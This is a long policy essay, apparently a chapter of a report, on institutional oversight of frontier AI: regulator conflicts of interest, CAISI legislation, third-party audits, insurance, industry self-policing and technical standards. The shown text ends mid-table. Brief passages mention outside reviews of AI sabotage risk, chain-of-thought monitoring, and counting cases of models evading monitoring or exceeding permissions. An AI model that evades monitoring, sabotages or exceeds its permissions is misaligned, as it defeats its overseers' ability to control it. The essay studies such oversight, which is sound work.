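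The FAA kept both duties for another 22 years. In February 1996 an internal memo suggested that the agency reconsider whether the budget airline ValuJet was fit to fly. Three months later a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. Senior officials at first defended the airline's safety, but the FAA grounded it within weeks. That October Congress removed the agency's duty to promote aviation. The legislators who negotiated the change wrote that they did not mean to alter the FAA's organisation or functions, and the change had little effect.

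The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees approve some work on its behalf, because it could not afford enough engineers to check everything. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

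During development, Boeing gave the MAX's new flight-control software more power to push the nose down but did not make this clear to key FAA officials. The software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and it contributed to a crash in October 2018. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346.

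The 1996 reform changed the FAA's legal purpose, but the agency still depended on Boeing's engineers and information. Congress had also pressed it to delegate more, most recently in a law passed weeks before the first crash. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and restricted its delegation of reviews of critical new features. An AI regulator with a clear safety mandate could also fail if only the developers understood the models.

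### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, sold offshore drilling rights, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. The royalties and sales often brought the government more than $10 billion a year. The agency's inspection force did not keep up with the industry's move into deep water, and by 2010 about 60 inspectors covered nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

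Inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from oil companies. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. The agency had considered requiring safety-management plans since 1991, but the industry resisted and the plans remained voluntary.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The Interior Department soon announced that it would split the MMS into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. It also made the safety plans compulsory. Inspectors no longer worked for the people who sold the drilling rights, but both groups still answered to the interior secretary, who could favour production. In 2019 the safety bureau relaxed some of the well-control rules it had adopted in 2016.

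Britain separated regulation from promotion more fully after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the national workplace-safety agency, which had no role in promoting oil production.

### CAISI's two jobs

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a "pro-innovation" purpose. The Trump administration has since renamed it again, but the duties listed on its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, have hardly changed. The centre tests whether models can help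 with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It must also act as industry's main contact in government and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

These duties can conflict. If CAISI published proof that an American model was dangerous, foreign governments could use it to justify the regulation that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

CAISI cannot block a model or fine anyone, so capture would mostly show up as missing or softened findings. CAISI also depends on companies giving it access voluntarily. Tanner and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to testing before release, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. A friendly relationship may have helped CAISI get those agreements. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants a larger national testing centre, argues in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability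 and Security* that CAISI's evaluations have been consistently rigorous and have earned it credibility with companies and officials.

CAISI's independence is nevertheless weakening. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said in November that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down findings to suit the industry. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money. They may be right, but a president who wants credit for an AI boom has the same incentives as the AEC did.

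CAISI also lacks a leader who could resist pressure. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The halt in publishing is not quite complete. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) covered the reported order on 10 June, but NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six days later. If CAISI published only the weaknesses of foreign models, it would be putting its promotional job ahead of its testing job.

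### The bill to make CAISI permanent

Congress has not yet written CAISI into law, so a commerce secretary could abolish it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write it into law. The bill has five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June.

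Funding was the hardest question to settle. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it, then withdrew the amendment until members could agree on a figure. In his opening statement, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, suggested going even higher than the amendments. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told Congress in January that CAISI could use more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. The Great American AI Act draft includes a larger sum, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

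| Body or proposal | Funding per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, 2027–2032 | $20 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2027–2029 | $100 million on average |

The bills would only authorise these amounts, and Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budget. For comparison, AI super PACs spent almost eight times CAISI's yearly budget on the 2026 congressional elections.

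According to a PolicyRisk summary, the bill would require a director within three months and let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay. For five years, CAISI would need a company's consent before publishing information the company had shared, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. Companies would probably share more under those terms, but they could also block publication of embarrassing findings, and a regulator would have to obtain the same evidence by other means.

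The bill has broad support but no clear route through Congress. In their September letter, Rep. Lori Trahan and nine colleagues pointed to dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

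### Who should review models?

Executive Order 14409 made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the lead agencies for the government's access to new models. NIST has only a consulting role, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new system would connect with CAISI's testing agreements. This split could protect the work from Commerce's interest in promoting companies, but each agency has its own interests. The NSA defends government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is good at hacking is both a danger and a useful tool to it. The AEC had a similar conflict because it both made weapons and regulated reactors.

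The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's bill with Obernolte, would give its standard-setting and emergency powers to a new Office of AI Security, led by the planned under secretary of commerce. This would be better than giving those powers to CAISI, whose staff need companies' goodwill. But the office would still be part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business.

The Commerce Department has tried this kind of internal separation before. Until 1987 the same branch promoted exports and controlled sensitive ones. Congress then gave export controls their own under secretary, and they now have a separate bureau. This made one office clearly responsible for the controls, but could not protect them from the president. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell a powerful chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue.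 The deal gives the government income from sales it also restricts, which was part of the MMS's conflict.

An independent commission outside Commerce would be safer from this pressure, but it would take Congress longer to create and would start without experienced staff. A reasonable compromise is to start the office in Commerce and set a date by which Congress must decide whether to move it.

### The EU AI Office

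The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while other units in the Office support European AI research and companies. The Commission is also investing heavily in AI computing centres, and it proposed the 16-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but the Commission itself enforces the rules for the most powerful models.

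The arrangement has some protections. Most leading AI developers are American, so officials have less reason to shield them for the sake of European industry, although a case against France's Mistral would test that. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, and companies can challenge fines at the EU's Court of Justice. The greater risk is that trade pressure from Washington, or the Commission's own campaign for competitiveness, will discourage the Office from opening cases.

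The Commission could move enforcement to another department, as it did in 2010 when it transferred responsibility for medicines from its industry department to its health department. A 2014 attempt to reverse the transfer failed after health groups and members of the European Parliament protested.

### Design choices available now

The easiest reform would be to move CAISI's duty to fight foreign regulation to Commerce's trade officials, who already promote American exports. CAISI could keep advising companies on tests, because that helps both safety and industry.

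A fixed term of five or six years would help a director outlast the politician who chose them, but fixed terms offer weaker protection than they used to. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, four years before his term ended, and the Supreme Court has let Trump remove members of other independent bodies while they fought their dismissals in court. Congress should therefore also require the president to publish reasons for a dismissal, and name a career deputy who takes over automatically.

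A levy on the largest developers could fund the regulator. At 0.1 percent of $100 billion in annual development spending, it would raise $100 million a year. Congress should set the rate in law, because an agency that negotiates its fees with companies gives them a chance to bargain over its work. The levy should not depend on how many models the agency approves, which would reward leniency, or on how many hours it takes, which would reward delay.

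The limit of 15 expert hires is harder to defend. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that a regulator needs enough specialists to question a developer's account in detail, and Obernolte himself proposed removing the limit. Staff should have to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about recent or prospective employers. A long ban on joining the industry after they leave might do more harm than good, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them would refuse the job.

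Publication matters most for a body with no power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules, and its influence comes largely from publishing what it finds. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the FAA freely. A law could require CAISI to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days. The company would first have a chance to correct errors and remove trade secrets, but it could not block publication.

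Existing openness laws are too slow for this purpose. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House refused to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. A Senate bill on CAISI would at least add audits by the Government Accountability Office and an inspector general, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

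Public reports can also guard against excessive caution. If the Office of AI Security had to publish how long each review took, what it found and what users probably lost because of the delay, companies could use that evidence to challenge needless delays. The NRC's critics waited decades for Congress to make it consider the benefits of nuclear technology.

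## Auditors, insurers and industries that police themselves

Auditors, insurers and industry associations can do much of the checking that a small public agency cannot. They can pay engineers market salaries, and companies bear the cost instead of taxpayers. This approach appeals to governments that put innovation first, and the Trump administration chose it for frontier AI in 2026.

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White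 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

Commentators on the accord disagree about whether private oversight needs state backing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation, though with open questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

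AI companies have made similar promises before. In 2023 seven of them promised the Biden administration that independent experts would do some of their security testing, but O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation replaced them, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Researchers later scored 16 signatories on public evidence that they had kept their promises, and the average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent. Some companies may have protected their weights without saying so, but outsiders could not tell, which is the problem an audit is meant to solve.

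### Who picks, pays and admits the auditor

In an independent audit, an outside auditor with access to the evidence checks a developer's safety claims. The auditor and the developer first agree on what the audit will cover. The auditor then reads internal documents, interviews staff and tests models. The developer can correct factual errors before the auditor gives the full report to the developer's board and publishes a shorter version.

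*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for auditing AI companies. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, which a review before release can miss.

They also propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential evidence and a broader review of the company. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an auditor today cannot promise to catch a company that is determined to hide something.

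Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may lose the contract by being too strict. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and often reported illegal readings as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

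AI companies could pay into a similar pool, and a neutral body could assign the auditors. Checking the auditors' work would be harder than checking a pollution audit, because it is easier to measure smoke again than to judge whether a model would deceive its developer.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

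An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change.

### What outside reviewers did in 2025 and 2026

The nonprofit METR has done some of the closest outside reviews so far. In October 2025 it reviewed the full text of a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic had removed some passages from the public version, and METR judged that the removals were justified on balance. In March 2026 it reviewed the full text of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

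A third review, in May, covered Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence carried over from the previous review: five unpublished passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR received much more than the public does, but in all three reviews it was criticising an argument that Anthropic had written.

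METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR made public, but METR says they had no control over its conclusions.

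That is close to a real audit, except that the companies took part by choice and could keep embarrassing evidence private. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

An audit also needs someone inside the company who can act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to set up independent audits and found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The board committees in the accord could serve as that body if they have the power to stop a release as well as read reports.

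There are also few experienced auditors. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. But Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans to promote audits and run pilots, not to become the industry's auditor. Accounting and cybersecurity firms may do the audits instead, though most have little experience of testing models for deception.

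### Private regulators with a government licence

An auditor checks a company against rules that someone else has written. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark propose letting private firms write the rules too:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show their methods can achieve this.
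3. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Officials would not need to know how to test a model, and the methods could change as fast as the technology. But developers may choose the most lenient regulator, and the government may not notice until too late. Suppose the government tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per developer each year, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. If that regulator oversees five developers for ten years, there is still a 60 percent chance that no catastrophe happens and its record looks perfect, even though the risk was ten times too high. To detect this, the government would have to check smaller failures and repeat some of the regulator's tests.

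How the government pays these regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). In the model, rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe developers worked badly, because developers adapted to the level of scrutiny and the regulators then had little reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught.

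State legislators have proposed a voluntary version with "independent verification organisations", an idea promoted by the nonprofit Fathom. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license these organisations. Developers they certified would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The defence would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but it would also have weakened victims' claims when a certificate turned out to be wrong. A milder version could presume that a certified company had been careful and let victims prove otherwise. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan, with licensed assessors for the largest developers.

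### What insurance can and cannot price

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to be strict. It inspects a company, estimates the likely losses and sets a premium. It can lower the premium for good precautions or refuse to insure a reckless company. In the nineteenth century, insurers helped make steam boilers safer this way, but boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked.

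Suppose an AI developer buys insurance that pays up to $1 billion a year, and three kinds of accident are possible.

| Damage | Chance per year | Average yearly loss to society | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $500 billion | 0.1% | $500 million | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$515 million** | **$16 million** |

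Excluding the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium would be $16 million, about 3 percent of the expected damage. The worst accident accounts for nearly all of that damage but only $1 million of the premium.

Now suppose a safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of the worst accident. It would save society $250 million a year on average but lower the premium by only $0.5 million. If the company has $20 billion of its own assets to lose beyond its insurance, the measure would save it another $10 million a year on average. The company would therefore gain $10.5 million a year from a measure that costs $20 million, so it would have no financial reason to adopt it.

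Making companies buy more insurance would help, but no insurer could cover $500 billion. The nuclear industry partly solves this problem through the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957. Each American reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. If five AI companies each pledged $10 billion in the same way, they would cover only a tenth of the worst loss in the example, but each would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because a rival's accident could cost it up to $10 billion.

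Ordinary AI accidents are easier to insure. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents. Other insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

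### The standards offer at the G7

AI executives have proposed a private overseer for their industry. France invited several of them to the G7 summit of leading democracies in Évian in June 2026. There, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Dario Amodei asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that President Trump and his officials talked with the executives about a US-led effort on global standards.

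AI executives disagree about how much power the state should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their written plans. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a model from its first day. Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to frontier models as leverage.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown if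 it found major risks.

The voluntary start is the weakest part of this plan. FINRA has power because nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. In the Brookings article, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, therefore urges the G7 to accept the offer only if government and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. One of his examples is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no army or courts, but banks become wary of any country on its blacklist. However, compulsory certification would be open to the same objection as a licence, that start-ups can afford it less easily than large companies.

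An essay in Lawfare says that its author proposed a FINRA for AI in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. By July the administration was considering such a regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal would put it under the SEC, which Fortune (2026) called the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such a body. But The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order made little headway.

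Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The September accord provides auditors but no common standard for them to apply.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 damaged one company's reactor and hurt the reputation of the whole US nuclear industry. By December the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other plants spends about two weeks at each plant and then grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has shared them at meetings of the utilities' chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's own insurance company also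 uses the grades to help set premiums.

American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by 2002, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, though the government also tightened its rules after the accident.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of how INPO worked, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. But INPO also needed the state. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's directors a severe report on its management, and the top executives soon left.

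Peer inspection did not catch everything. INPO's visits failed to reveal the acid damage at Davis-Besse before workers found it in 2002.

### Asilomar and the power of research money

Biologists also restrained themselves in the 1970s, when they learned to combine genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume them. They matched precautions to the estimated danger, so a riskier experiment needed a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab.

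The scientists' agreement was not binding, but in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned it into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded. In 1981 NIH withdrew grants from Martin Cline, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

NIH could not enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines on companies that did not take its money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, many of which would have extended the guidelines to private laboratories. None of the bills passed, because scientists lobbied against them and new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway. NIH then relaxed them as the evidence improved, which would have been harder with a statute. The episode is a good precedent for governments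 that worry about regulating too early.

Frontier AI developers rely mostly on private money, so a threat to withdraw research grants would hardly affect them. Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar had succeeded partly because most of the scientists worked at public institutions and didn't have today's commercial interests. Government contracts are the nearest substitute for grants as leverage. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of companies that sell AI to the government, especially for health and defence.

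### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. From 1975, American financial rules increasingly relied on ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised, so borrowers needed a good rating whether or not investors trusted it.

In the 2000s banks bundled risky home loans into securities and could take them to whichever agency offered the best rating. Moody's revenue from rating such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. In 2006 it gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at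 once.

A law that requires AI audits could create the same kind of guaranteed demand. If AI companies chose their own auditors, a lenient auditor could win business without earning anyone's trust. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to many of these securities, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors. The final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and borrowers still choose and pay the agencies.

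### When self-policing holds

Companies have the best reason to police one another when each suffers from the others' failures. AI companies do suffer from each other's failures to some extent, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to bills that would bind its rivals too. But they can also gain from a rival's accident, because a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day. American nuclear utilities in 1979 had less to gain from each other's accidents because they mostly had local monopolies. A shared liability pool would give AI companies a stronger reason to prevent each other's accidents by making them help pay for the damage.

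AI companies would also hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect their work. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023, shares safety practices but cannot inspect or punish its members. Researchers had worried that competition law might limit such cooperation, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A narrow exemption from that law for sharing safety information would help. Professional auditors could also carry out the inspections instead of rivals' engineers.

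Self-policing also needs a credible threat from outside. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House task force overseeing the accord told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet on the day of the signing Trump had promised never to stifle the technology. The administration can punish a company, as it showed with export controls in June, but no published rule sets a penalty for breaking the accord. Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028, will give companies a stronger reason to take auditors seriously.

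Finally, inspectors need to see small failures before a large one occurs. INPO could count unplanned shutdowns and compare plants long before any reactor melted down. AI auditors could count the times a model evaded monitoring or exceeded its permissions, but only if companies record such events in the same way. The six companies could agree on common definitions when they write their internal standards in January. The accord already says that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and a shared record of near misses would be a tested practice for legislators to codify.

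## Technical standards and networks of government testing institutes

Before AI companies can compare near misses, they have to agree on what counts as one and which details to record. Experts write agreements like this into technical standards, which set out a common way to build, test or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are drafting a standard for the data that AI incident reports should contain, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

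Technical standards are voluntary at first, so governments that oppose new binding rules can easily accept them. Contracts, courts and laws can later make them hard to ignore.

### From proposal to vote

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. ISO describes six stages:

1. A country or committee proposes a standard, and the committee's participating members vote on it for three months. A majority must approve, and at least five members must offer experts.
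2. A working group writes a draft. Its members act as independent experts and do not represent their countries.
3. The committee's national members comment on the draft until they reach consensus. Committees can sometimes skip this stage, according to Standard Norge, Norway's standards body.
4. All ISO members get about three months to comment and vote. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.
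5. Members vote for two more months on the final text, with the same thresholds.
6. ISO publishes the standard.

Suppose 36 committee members and 12 other countries vote at stage four. If 24 committee members approve the draft, 12 vote against it, and the other countries all approve, it just meets both tests. One more objection, even from a country that took no part in the drafting, would send it back.

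Developing a standard usually takes about three years, including eight months for the three votes. If the length of tasks that AI agents can do doubles every seven months, the slowest rate the UN panel gives, agents that could do one-hour tasks when a committee started work would be able to do 35-hour tasks by the time it published. At that pace, standards for testing a model would go out of date sooner than standards for managing an organisation.

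ISO and IEC set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and China also takes part. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more. Each country has one vote, but employers pay most of the experts, so large companies can afford to send more of them. Consumer groups and trade unions can read the committee's documents through the liaison bodies that ISO lists, but they cannot vote.

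SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work by setting a policy, assessing risks, assigning responsibility, checking its own performance and correcting faults. An outside body can then certify the organisation. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that it had received a certificate covering four of its AI services, and it passed a follow-up audit a year later.

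An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a sound process, but the standard does not limit what a model can do. A certified developer could still release a model that is good at hacking.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Buyers can make a standard a condition of their contracts. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a basic computer-security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some contracts that involve personal data. A health ministry could likewise require suppliers to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

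Courts can also give weight to a standard. When someone sues over an accident, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but an appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

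Texas's 2025 AI law includes a link of this kind. It gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework.

A World Trade Organization agreement also requires countries that regulate products to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru used this rule to defeat a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for Peruvian fish too. A country whose AI rules ignored ISO's standards could face a similar challenge. However, the agreement covers goods, so it applies much more clearly to AI inside a machine than to a chatbot on a website.

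The EU gives standards the most direct legal effect, through a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a product is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it follows a standard that the Commission has cited for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities who disagree have to prove that the product breaks the law. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that its product meets the requirement.

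This effect does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those in the AI Act and asked for a new standard.

### Europe's late standards

In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards cover "high-risk" AI, which the AI Act defines by use, such as hiring or law enforcement. The organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, was due to finish by August 2025, but in April of that year Euronews (2025) reported that the work would extend into 2026.

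AI standards are hard to write partly because they raise political questions. Engineers know how to specify the strength of a cable, but a standard for hiring software has to address how much bias is acceptable.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the public comment stage, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

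Outsiders have little chance to judge whether they were right. In April 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission about a complaint that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. Her letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished standards. The court did not decide whether this also applies to drafting documents.

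JTC 21's first standard written for the AI Act came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management and should help companies comply with one article of the act. The standard gives them no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. JTC 21 still had 35 standards in development that month.

The risk-management standard is further behind. Germany's consultation on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The quality-management standard was published about nine months after its consultation began. At that pace, the risk-management standard would appear around June 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it. Skipping the final vote could save time.

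### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, before most of the standards existed. The EU therefore postponed the rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May and that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June.

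| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
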